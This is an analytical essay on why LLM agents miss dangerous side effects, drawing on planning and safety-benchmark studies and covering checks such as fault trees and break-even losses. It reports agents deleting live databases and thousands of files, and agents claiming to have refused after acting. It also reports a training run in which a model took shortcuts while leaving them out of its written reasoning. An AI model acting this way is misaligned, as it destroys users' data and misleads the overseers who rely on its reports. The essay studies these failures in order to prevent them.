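An agent that does not know something can find out or assume an answer. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In one set of 100 problems, the agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building. It knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. A *conservative* agent planned only as far as it had seen. An *aggressive* agent guessed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin, then made a new plan if a move failed.

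The two kinds of agent solved about the same share of problems. The aggressive ones made many more failed moves, but they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when Huang and colleagues gave them statistics about the building, such as that one room was west of another 83% of the time. Without the statistics, they saved few calls.

The aggressive agents treated these statistics almost as facts. This is pruning, because the agent keeps the most likely layout and drops the rest. A plan that relies on three independent connections, each with an 83% chance of existing, has only a 57% chance of working.

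Some of this overconfidence may come from the format the agents write in. Huang and colleagues measured it in agents that describe the building in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and pass the description to a conventional planning program. In the version they used, a connection is either present or absent, so an agent told to fill the gaps cannot write that it is 83% sure. Whether the model or the format causes the overconfidence, the planning program never receives the 17% chance that the agent is wrong.

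In a second set of problems, about moving household objects, conservative agents again made fewer failed attempts than aggressive ones when they planned directly, but more when they wrote PDDL. So caution about unknown facts does not help an agent that makes other mistakes in describing the problem.

A failed move in these experiments did no damage. The simulator returned an error message and the agent tried again. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where mistakes do little harm and conservative planning where they are harmful or irreversible. They also tested a compromise that starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. It worked fairly well in the building, but it would not protect the backup, which the first failure would destroy.

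### Agents that could have looked

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues let agents choose between inspecting their surroundings and changing them. The 50 tasks included stacking blocks, assigning patients to hospital beds and moving internet traffic between servers. An impossible action, such as sending traffic to a full server, ended the attempt. The instructions warned the agents about this and advised them to check the current state when unsure.

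Across 600 attempts, agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions. They never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. About two thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. The best agent solved 40% of the solvable tasks, but the same model solved 77.5% when it wrote out a whole plan in advance.

Nothing in these tasks was random, so a perfect agent could have tracked every change without looking. Failing to look was therefore not always a mistake, but looking would have revealed the danger in most of the fatal actions. The researchers deliberately chose models without long reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each), and today's agents are much stronger. The results are therefore better evidence that agents can fail this way than of how often current agents do.

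Adding a critic did not help. A second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it, but fatal actions still ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect anything itself, so it was unlikely to supply information the agent lacked, such as whether a backup existed.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, gave an agent an explicit belief. A separate program applied Bayes' rule to everything the agent had observed and showed GPT-4o only the resulting probabilities. They tested this on the original Tiger problem, in which opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100.

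After one listen, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85×10 − 0.15×100 = −6.5. A second listen that agrees with the first raises the chance of being right to 97%, and opening is then worth about +6.7. Without the program, GPT-4o always opened a door at once and succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, whether or not it was asked to describe its belief in words. With the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40.

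This is a small test of how a model weighs an unlikely but large loss. The prompt named the tiger and gave the payoffs, so the agent's list of outcomes included the disaster. The agent still acted as though an 85% chance of being right were good enough. An agent can therefore choose poorly even when its list of outcomes is complete.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. In a separate run with the same settings, the agent with the program succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts, or 84%. On a larger problem with 64 states, it had no clear advantage in total reward. Someone must also give the program the possible states in advance, so it cannot add a backup that its designers left out.

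### Plans that work only in the prediction

An agent can test a plan before using it by having a language model predict what would happen. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. Once all the orders are known, the rules fully determine the next position, so a program can check every prediction.

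The table gives the share of positions that each model predicted without error. The researchers trained the Qwen model on 20,000 examples, half with everyone's orders and half with only the agent's own.

| Model | Given every player's orders | Given only the agent's own orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |

When the agent knew only its own orders, its plans succeeded more often in games simulated by GPT-6-Sol and the trained models than in the real game. Plans made using a model also did far worse in the real game than plans made using the game program itself. The model has to predict what six opponents will do, and it returns one position instead of the range of positions that might follow.

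Ni and colleagues had an agent use a model's predictions to choose the best of up to ten candidate moves. Considering more candidates led to better results when the model had everyone's orders. When it had only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of candidates, but the real gain barely changed.

Suppose an agent compares ten commands that would all destroy the backup, and its model has an independent 1-in-10 chance of failing to predict the loss for each. There is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one command looks safe, and the agent will then pick one that does. A longer search gives the agent more chances to find a plan whose danger its model fails to predict.

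The experiment measured ordinary setbacks in a game, and the opponents were programs that always played the same way in the same position. It doesn't show how often models overlook rare disasters. But an agent on a company server similarly has to predict what colleagues will do, since they may move, copy or delete files while it works. In the game, asking GPT-6-Sol to predict the other players' behavior as well as the position raised its score from 7.5% to 11.9%, so part of the problem was too little reasoning about the other players.

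### Predicting side effects

Predicting harm is more important for agents than for chatbots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence after a model writes it but cannot undo a deletion an agent has already made.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested agents on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. The household results show how often agents reached their goal but failed a safety check. The last column gives the share of successes that were confirmed safe.

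| Model | Completed the household task | Completed it with confirmed safety | Share of successes confirmed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6% | 23.0% | 30% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.2% | 20.4% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7% | 28.3% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.5% | 27.5% | 28% |

Some runs count as unconfirmed only because a safety check gave no clear answer. Excluding them raises the safe completion rates to between 23% and 34%, which is still low. The models that completed more tasks were not much safer.

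Zhao and colleagues then added a second call to a model, which predicted the consequences of each action. When the agents could choose whether to ask for a prediction, they asked in 25% to 47% of the computer tasks. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the new action was rarely safer. When a program blocked any action predicted to have bad consequences, all four models broke fewer rules in the computer tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 76.8 to 85.1. Results on the household tasks were mixed, and the computer tasks used about six times as much text.

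These agents broke fewer rules, but that is weak evidence that they foresaw more. When the researchers replaced Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points. Reversing the predictions raised the score to 90.1, but it also cut task completion from 82.4 to 13.7, and agents that get little done break few rules.

The predictions were also less reliable than their accuracy suggested. If only 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that labels every action safe is right 99.9% of the time but misses every dangerous one. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the seven models they tested as predictors. The models could be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of the risky cases, and several missed many more when they had to predict beyond the next action. In one case, an agent went ahead without checking anything because the predicted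 risk was zero.

The benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognize when they should not act. In one example, an agent is told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent checks that the seat is available before canceling. Canceling is harmless if there is a seat but may leave the traveler stranded if there isn't, so an agent that lists only "flight changed" as the outcome has merged two very different outcomes.

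### Three reports of lost data

Real accidents might be the best evidence of what agents overlook. For each accident, we can ask whether the agent never considered the loss, considered and dismissed it, or considered and accepted it.

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of a company called PocketOS, wrote that an AI agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. This is probably the deletion that Mallett described. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. The dispute is about who should have prevented the loss, and it doesn't show what the agent had considered. The agent could have deleted the data that quickly without ever thinking about customer data, or because it had judged the risk acceptable.

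The second case has a more informative cause. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. If that account is right, the agent probably expected to erase a database and accepted that because it thought the database was disposable. The mix-up alone doesn't show whether the agent never considered that the database might be live, or considered it and dismissed it as too unlikely.

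In the third case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. That is too fast for most people to notice and intervene. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are Windows folders that act as links to other folders. A command that follows a junction can delete files in a folder the user never named.

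If a folder contains a junction, which is a link to another folder, "delete this folder" could mean deleting only the link or also deleting everything in the folder it points to. The agent seems to have merged these two outcomes or never thought of the second. But it may have known about junctions and assumed the folder had none. To tell which, we would need to know what it checked before it ran the command.

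None of the three accounts gives good reason to think an agent weighed the full loss and accepted it, though they don't rule it out. An apology afterwards, like the one in the title of Antipov's article, can't settle the question. The agent writes it after the outcome is known, and a model can explain its mistake convincingly whether or not the explanation matches what led to the command. Repeating the task on a copy of the system with a larger stated loss would give better evidence, because an agent that had weighed the loss should become more careful.

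### What written reasoning can show

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators look there for the missing outcome. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes a systematic test in which a second language model reads the record of each run and judges separately whether the agent considered a risky action in its reasoning and whether it took that action.

Separating the two questions is useful, but the test counts the agent as having considered the risky action whenever it took it, because agents often consider an action before taking it. An agent that deletes a backup by accident is an exception. An agent can also consider an action without considering its results. The agent with the full disk considers the broad command, but may never think of the backup.

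An agent's written reasoning may also leave out something that affected its choice. In one training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this doesn't show that it took fewer, because the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

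Those figures concern shortcuts, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent foresees a disaster and doesn't mention it. They show that training can remove a subject from the reasoning without removing the behavior. If an agent never mentions a backup in its reasoning, that is some evidence that it overlooked the backup, but weaker evidence if the model was trained to avoid mentioning risks.

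An agent's mention of a danger doesn't prove that the danger affected its choice. An agent may write "I should be careful with backups" before every deletion and still run the same command each time. The experiment with irrelevant predictions gives some reason to worry about this, because Qwen's safety score improved even when the text it received contained nothing useful about the action.

An agent's final message is even less reliable. *AgentAbstain* reports that some agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. An agent that can be wrong about whether it acted is also unreliable about what it was thinking beforehand. The log of commands is much better evidence. If it shows that the agent listed the directory's contents and opened the backup's description before deleting everything, it is hard to argue that the agent had no information about the backup.

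### The case that stronger models foresee more than people

Agents are not necessarily worse at listing outcomes than the people they replace. People leave things off their lists too. The mechanics who looked at incomplete diagrams of car faults barely noticed that whole categories were missing. A language model's training text describes far more accidents than any one administrator has seen, and the model can check every file in a directory, a task that would bore a person. A current model would very likely mention backups if asked what could go wrong with a broad delete command.

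Some of the experiments also suggest that stronger models have better foresight. In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, agents had to recognize when a task was impossible. All the models did this badly, succeeding in 32 of 360 attempts overall, but the two stronger ones accounted for 27 of those successes. The choice of model also affected planning more than the choice of prompt or agent design did. Zhao and colleagues found that some newer models anticipated risks as part of their own reasoning, without making a separate prediction.

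I'd expect this trend to continue for dangers that a model can recognize once it thinks about them.

It is less clear for dangers that the model would recognize but does not consider. Three of the four models completed nearly all the household tasks, but fewer than a third of their successes were confirmed safe. Pursuing the goal did not lead them to check for side effects. Prompting a model to look for hazards may narrow that gap.

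None of these experiments gave the same tasks to people, so they cannot show whether models overlook more than people do. A comparison would also have to account for mistakes that many copies of a model share. Two administrators with different experience will often overlook different things, and one may catch the other's mistake, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, much like the investors who all missed the same crisis. Even if each copy foresees more than a typical administrator, a danger that one copy misses may be missed by all the others.

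## Testing how the listed outcomes are grouped

A *framing check* tests whether a planner's choice depends on how it listed and grouped the outcomes. A tester can split a group and ask about its parts, record the best and worst values in each group, calculate how bad an ignored case would have to be to change the choice, or refine a coarse model wherever its plan fails. Because all these checks start from the planner's existing list or model, they can recover dangers that the planner merged or dropped, but they seldom reveal one that nobody considered.

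### Splitting a cell and asking again

A *split-and-merge test* compares two descriptions of the same decision. The tester divides a cell into smaller ones that together cover the same cases, asks the planner for the probability and utility of each part, and recalculates the expected utility of every option. The tester can also merge two cells and ask for a single probability and utility. If the planner maximizes expected utility, regrouping should not change the value of any option. If it does, at least one of the two sets of answers is wrong.

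Suppose the agent with the full disk has listed one outcome for the broad delete command, "disk space freed", and valued it at +10. It values careful deletion at +8. The table shows how the agent might answer after three different splits of the "disk space freed" outcome.

| How the tester splits "disk space freed" | The agent's new answers | Expected utility of the broad command |
|---|---|---|
| By whether the first file name starts with A–M or N–Z | 0.5×10 + 0.5×10 | +10 |
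| By whether the command deleted anything useful | 0.9×12.2 − 0.1×10 | +9.98 |
| By whether the company still has a copy of its data | 0.999×10 − 0.001×50,000 | −40.01 |

The first split doesn't reveal the problem, and neither would more splits like it. If the backup is equally likely to be in either half, both halves have a true average of −40.01, but the agent gives both the typical value of +10. The second split comes closer to revealing the problem, but the agent again uses a typical value, −10, for "something useful". Only the third split reverses the agent's choice, but a tester who thinks of it has almost thought of the backup already.

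The number of tests depends on how many splits the tester tries. Splitting each of ten cells in twenty ways takes 200 tests. Some dangers appear only when two conditions hold at once. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, so testing every pair in all ten cells takes another 1,900 tests.

When the answers do change, the test doesn't show which set is right, so the planner still needs evidence about the new cells. For example, unpacking made people's estimates of unnatural deaths less accurate.

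*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports a test of a statistical model that estimates the probability of consciousness. The researchers merged nine categories for the strength of evidence into five, reran the model hundreds of times, and got similar estimates. This is good evidence that the results did not depend on fine distinctions between categories. The test did not examine the effect of evidence that the model left out.

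### How language models answer regrouped questions

A split-and-merge test relies on the planner's answers, and AI models often give incoherent ones. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested models that assign a probability to each option in multiple-choice questions about images. For a question about where a guitar was in relation to a dog, one model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave it only 0.31 and chose "center".

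Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave the merged option a probability that was, on average, 11.5 percentage points lower than the total for its parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option's probability was at least 5 points lower than that of its most probable part. The largest model in the same family did better, with an average shortfall of 5.4 points.

Noh and colleagues found that the average of its parts' scores predicted a merged option's score better than their sum did. If an agent made this error with the twenty ways of losing data, each with a probability of 0.0005, it might give "data lost" a probability near 0.0005 instead of 0.01. Grouping the losses would then no longer raise their probability above a threshold of 0.001. Their questions were about pictures and had at most six options, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an agent's plans.

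Training the smallest model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but also increased the average amount of probability that shifted when outcomes were merged or split, from 14.8 to 19.3 points. Training the model on regrouped versions of each question, all with targets calculated from one set of probabilities, reduced the average shift to 5.8 points.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran similar tests on text. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked about each label separately, about its negation ("not X") and about the other two labels together ("Y or Z"). They compared Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

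| Average result | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three separate probabilities | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "X" plus "not X" | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| "Y or Z" minus "not X" | 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The last row shows the opposite of the unpacking effect in people. Both models gave the same event a slightly lower probability when its description listed specific cases. A tester therefore can't assume that naming particular disasters will raise the probability a model assigns to them.

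The Qwen figures come from the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. When the model wrote out a probability instead, its probabilities for "X" and "not X" added up to 1.05 on average. The test result therefore depends partly on how the tester measures the probability.

Random variation can also look like incoherence. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that repeated answers vary most for middling probabilities. Li and colleagues therefore asked Jev every question twice. They found that the sum of its probabilities for "X" and "not X" differed from 1 by an average of about five times what random variation would produce.

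The test was cheap, at less than 8 cents for 3,360 calls to Jev. But Jev gives probabilities to only two decimal places, and all its yes/no answers in the study were between 0.01 and 0.99, so it could not have output a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the backup under any grouping.

A tester should vary how the prompt presents the evidence and the available actions, as well as the outcomes. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that wrongly splitting groups of evidence without changing the content raised the models' measured response by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging groups lowered it by 9 to 32. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that a trivial rewording could determine whether a model accepted a default option, and that the number of available actions also mattered.

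### Consistent answers can share a blind spot

Inconsistent answers reveal a problem that a single test may miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related versions.

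Kelly and colleagues knew the correct answers to their exam, but a tester checking an agent's list of outcomes usually does not and can only compare the agent's answers with each other. An agent that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question would therefore fail the exam but pass a framing check.

Models can be very consistent without being more accurate. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), eight of the nine models gave matching answers to reworded questions 100% of the time, compared with about 85% for people. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on economics problems and found that adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 43.6%. The stability of their answers across five repetitions hardly changed, from 0.860 to 0.867 on a scale where 1 means the same answer every time.

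If a tester asks an agent about the broad command in ten different ways, and each wording has an independent 90% chance of failing to make the agent consider the backup, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten fail. But if they all fail for the same reason, such as a prompt that describes the directory as "old files", ten wordings are no better than one. Asking a different model may not help much either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that particular errors in everyday reasoning recurred across the models it tested, often on the same questions.

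Checking a list item by item has a related weakness, which is that it may not reveal what the list omits. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judging an answer claim by claim with judging it as a whole. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the claim-by-claim method was more accurate on questions about common misconceptions, at 97.5% against 94.5%. On another question set, judging the whole answer was more accurate, at 81.0% against 71.5%. The paper's hypothesis is that checking each claim helps a judge find contradictions but doesn't show what is missing. Similarly, a tester who examines only the outcomes an agent has listed would not see which ones it left out.

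### Keeping the best and worst values

A planner can keep the lowest value L(C) and the highest value H(C) of each cell as well as its average. It can then limit an option's expected utility without knowing how the cases inside each cell are distributed:

Σ P(C) × L(C) ≤ EU ≤ Σ P(C) × H(C).

The table applies this to the broad command as the agent divides its outcomes more finely.

| Cells | Lowest possible expected utility | Highest possible expected utility |
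|---|---|---|
| Everything together | −50,000 | +12.2 |
| Only logs deleted; something useful deleted | −4,989.02 | +9.98 |
| Only logs deleted; unfinished work deleted; backup deleted | −40.01 | −40.01 |

Careful deletion is worth +8, which lies inside the first two ranges, so the agent can't yet tell which option is better, even if its average for the broad command is +10. Each cell adds P(C) × (H(C) − L(C)) to the width of the range. In the second row, all 4,999 units of width come from "something useful deleted", so the agent should split that cell next.

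Haddawy and Doan (1994), in *Abstracting Probabilistic Actions*, apply the same idea to probabilities. They count a simplified action as correct only if every probability it implies is consistent with the detailed version. If the backup survives in some of the cases in a cell but not in others, the probability of losing it within that cell could be anything from 0 to 1, so a correct description cannot imply that the backup is safe.

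Haddawy and Doan also group similar actions. In their example, a truck can deliver tomatoes by a mountain road or a valley road. In sunny weather, there is a 20% chance that a tenth of the tomatoes will spoil on the valley road. A planner can calculate limits on the result of "drive there" without choosing a road. It can discard a whole group of plans if the group's best result is worse than another plan's worst result.

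This can save a lot of work, but keeping the limits tight requires long descriptions. If each group contains five smaller groups and there are six levels, the top description needs lists of 15,625 (5⁶) conditions and probabilities. Haddawy and Doan's second method keeps only the highest and lowest probabilities, which is more compact but gives wider ranges.

The lowest value also has to be realistic. An agent that never thought of the backup would use −10 as the lowest value for "something useful deleted". After the first split, its range would shrink to exactly 9.98, and it would confidently choose the broad command. If an agent is too pessimistic and assumes that careful deletion could also destroy the backup through some mistake, the two ranges may overlap until it has split nearly everything.

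### The break-even loss

A planner may know the probability of the cases it pruned but not their value. We can solve the earlier reversal condition for the missing number. If the pruned cases have a total probability of p, and the planner's favorite option leads by g in the remaining cases, they reverse the choice when the other option's average advantage in them is greater than

(1 − p) × g / p.

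The broad command is worth 2 units more than careful deletion except in the pruned backup state, which has a probability of 0.001. The *break-even loss* is how much worse the broad command must be in that state to cancel this advantage, which is 0.999 × 2 / 0.001 = 1,998, or about 2,000 units. Careful deletion is worth +8 in that state too, so it is the better choice only if the broad command is worth less than −1,990 there.

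The agent doesn't need to know that losing the backup would do 50,000 units of damage. It only has to decide whether a bad deletion could do 200 times as much damage as an ordinary cleanup does good. On a server that holds a company's data, it obviously could, so the agent should restore the pruned state and look more closely.

| Total probability pruned | Break-even loss when the lead is 2 units |
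|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 198 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,998 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 200,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 20 million |

The planner has to add up the pruned probabilities before it uses this table. In the earlier example, there were five ways to lose something irreplaceable, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The gap of 50,008 units is well below the break-even loss of 200,000 for any one of them, but above the break-even loss of about 40,000 for all five combined.

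A similar calculation works for sampling gaps. If 500 independent simulations were all harmless, the planner can be 95% confident that harmful results have a probability below about 0.006 in its model. At that probability, a loss of only about 330 units would cancel a lead of 2 units, so the 500 simulations are poor evidence for choosing a command that could do serious damage.

The check takes a single division if the planner saved the total probability of the outcomes it deleted. It is easier to apply than the bound on pruning error, which requires knowing the largest possible loss in advance. But the break-even loss is accurate only if the probability is. If the agent wrongly puts the chance of hitting the backup at 1 in 100,000, a loss of 50,000 looks acceptable. And if a disaster was never on the list, the planner has no probability to put into the formula.

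### Refining the model where a plan fails

Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a very coarse model and adds detail only where a failure shows it is needed. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2005) adapted this method from software verification to planning under uncertainty. It treats planning as a game against an opponent and sets a target value that the plan must reach.

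The coarse model is pessimistic by design. In a merged cell, the planner may use only moves available in every state of the cell, while the opponent may use any move available in at least one. Each cell has the reward of its worst state. Random events are not merged, so their probabilities remain exact. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if a plan reaches the target in the coarse model, some plan also reaches it in the detailed model.

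Suppose the agent can look inside the directory before it chooses a command, and its owner wants a plan worth at least 9. The method could then work like this:

1. The coarse model merges the directory with the backup and the directory without it. It also merges every result of the broad command into "disk space freed", with a value of −50,000. The best plan is careful deletion, worth 8, so the planner misses the target.
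2. The model produces a counterexample, the case in which the broad command destroys the backup. The planner checks this against the detailed model and finds that it cannot happen when the backup is elsewhere.
3. The planner splits "disk space freed" by value, then splits the directories by which command is better in each.
4. It plans again and uses the broad command only when the backup is elsewhere. This plan is worth 9.998, so the planner stops.

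If the counterexample had been possible throughout the detailed model, no plan could have reached the target of 9. The planner never has to separate old logs by date or size, because that would not help it reach the target.

Many planners use typical values in their coarse models instead of worst-case ones. A bad plan can then look good, so the planner has to test the plan itself in the detailed model before using it. If this test relies on random simulations, it can still miss outcomes that the simulations don't happen to sample.

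Counterexample-guided refinement is the strongest of these checks when a detailed model exists, because it finds the useful splits automatically. But it requires solving a new planning problem after every refinement, and in the worst case the planner ends up with the full detailed model. It also can't find anything the detailed model leaves out.

### Recovering a world model from choices

A language-model agent may have no written model to inspect. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a tester can work out an agent's predictions from its choices. One condition is that the agent is reasonably good at goals that take many steps.

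Suppose an action sometimes leads to a certain result. The tester has the agent choose between two goals. Both involve repeating the action n times, but one is to get the result at most k times and the other is to get it more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these goals. The tester then varies k to see where the agent switches. If n is 100 and the agent switches when k is around 30, it is acting as though the probability of the result were about 0.3.

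Let P be the true probability of the result, n the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a perfect agent with n at 100, this limit is about 0.065 when P is 0.3. When P is 0.001, the limit is about 0.0045, or four and a half times P. The recovered probability could then be zero, so the tester couldn't tell whether the agent had allowed for the backup. To guarantee an error of at most half the true probability, the tester would need goals with about 8,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may not need to learn improbable transitions at all.

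The method can do better than the upper limit the formula guarantees. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, it recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that completely failed at some goals. But the method recovers nothing from an agent that is competent only at goals it can reach in one step.

The proof also assumes that the agent can fully observe the state and can reach any state from any other. Losing the only backup violates the second condition because the agent can't recover the files. A tester could run the agent on a copy of the server and restore the files after each attempt, but the tester would have to know that the files were worth copying.

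*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends these results to agents that choose partly at random, that perform well only on average, or that can't observe everything. An average can hide a rare danger. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, so an error of 0.5 in one of them changes the average error by only 0.00025. Nayebi also points out that no such theorem can prove that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test. If no goal depends on the backup, the agent's choices need not show whether it has considered one.

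### Penalizing large changes

A coarse description can itself be a safety device. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function

U = u − μ × R,

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets the size of the penalty. To measure impact, designers choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds belong to the same cell if all these facts match. One version of R is

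R = max |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)|,

the largest change in any cell's probability that results from switching the AI on.

Armstrong and Levinstein want to stop a very powerful AI from transforming the world. Such a transformation would change a great many of these facts, so nobody would have to list every possible harm in advance. But the measure does not detect harms that don't change the chosen facts. Destroying one company's backup would not affect the air pressure in Dhaka and might not affect any of the other variables.

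Adding the backup to the variables may not be enough, because R depends on probability but not severity. The broad command changes the chance of losing the backup by 0.001. With μ at 1,000, the penalty is 1 unit, so the command is worth 9, still more than careful deletion at 8. The designers would need a μ above 2,000, which is close to the break-even loss. If a worthless log were also one of the variables, the agent would then be penalized just as much for a 1-in-1,000 chance of deleting it.

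This version of R also depends on how finely the variables divide the world. Suppose that with the AI off, the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million cells, and with the AI on, in any of a million different cells. The AI has completely changed where the world can end up, but no cell's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero. Adding up the sizes of the changes over all the cells would fix this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow that other versions of the measure could work.

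They also warn that several AIs could together have a large impact even if each has a small one. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but describe this as a patch for one problem, not a general solution.

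## Searching for missing outcomes and deciding when to stop

A planner can look for dangers that nobody has listed by working backward from a loss, examining each action for ways it could do harm, assuming that the plan has failed and asking why, or collecting separate lists from several people and models. These searches find real omissions, but they also produce false alarms, and none of them can prove that a list is complete. The planner therefore has to decide when another search is worthwhile and how seriously to take remote dangers that it has only imagined.

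### Working backward from a loss

To build a *fault tree*, an analyst writes a harm at the top, puts the events that could directly cause it underneath, and then does the same for each of those events. If any one of several causes is enough, their probabilities roughly add. If all of them have to happen together, their probabilities multiply, as long as the causes are independent.

Suppose the loss is "the company permanently loses its data" and the planned action is the broad delete command. Two things have to go wrong: the command deletes a backup, and no other copy works. There might be a backup in the directory (1 chance in 100), or a link in the directory might lead to a backup somewhere else (1 in 400). If the other copies fail 8 times in 100, the chance of the loss is

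(0.01 + 0.0025) × 0.08 = 0.001.

This is the same 1-in-1,000 chance as before, but the tree shows where it comes from. It also gives the agent two things to check: the links in the directory and the condition of the other copies.

In *Defeasible Decisions*, R. P. Loui suggests a similar search for AI planners. The planner picks a few especially good and bad states and works backward from each, temporarily treating chance events as if someone could choose them. This brings improbable routes into the analysis. The planner then estimates how likely each route is and combines the routes in one decision tree. It should also include the states that account for most of the probability, since the routes found this way may all be unlikely.

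Somebody still has to name the harm, but one harm can have many causes. The planner who took the missionaries across the river never thought of a leak. He might well have thought of one if he had written "the passengers drown" and asked how that could happen.

### Examining every action

Fault trees work best when accidents begin with something breaking. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that the assumptions behind such tools about what causes accidents are no longer complete. In a system that depends on software, every part can work as designed and the result can still be a disaster, as when a delete command erases the only backup.

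Leveson's alternative is *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every action a controller can take, the analyst considers four ways the action could be unsafe.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example for the broad delete command |
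|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when it is needed | The disk fills up and the server stops recording orders |
| The agent takes it when it does harm | The directory holds the only backup |
| The agent takes it too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes the old backup before the new one is complete |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The deletion follows a link into another folder |

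The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that the analyst also looks for cases in which the controller gives the right command but the system doesn't carry it out properly.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to do this work. A program creates an entry for every combination of controller, action and one of four types of unsafe action, so an agent with ten commands gets 40 entries. The model has to describe a danger in each entry or explain why there is none. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. But the model lists the losses and hazards and draws the diagram of controllers without a similar set of entries to fill in. If it leaves an action out of the diagram,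 the program creates no entries for that action.

Other grids vary the circumstances. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a model fills in 12 cells before a robot acts, covering four kinds of hazard at the level of the task, the environment and the user. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines up to three risk factors at a time, which turned 48 household scenarios into 365 hazardous ones. In one, a robot carrying hot soup stops suddenly to avoid a running child and spills the soup on the child. A model that considered the child and the soup separately could easily miss this.

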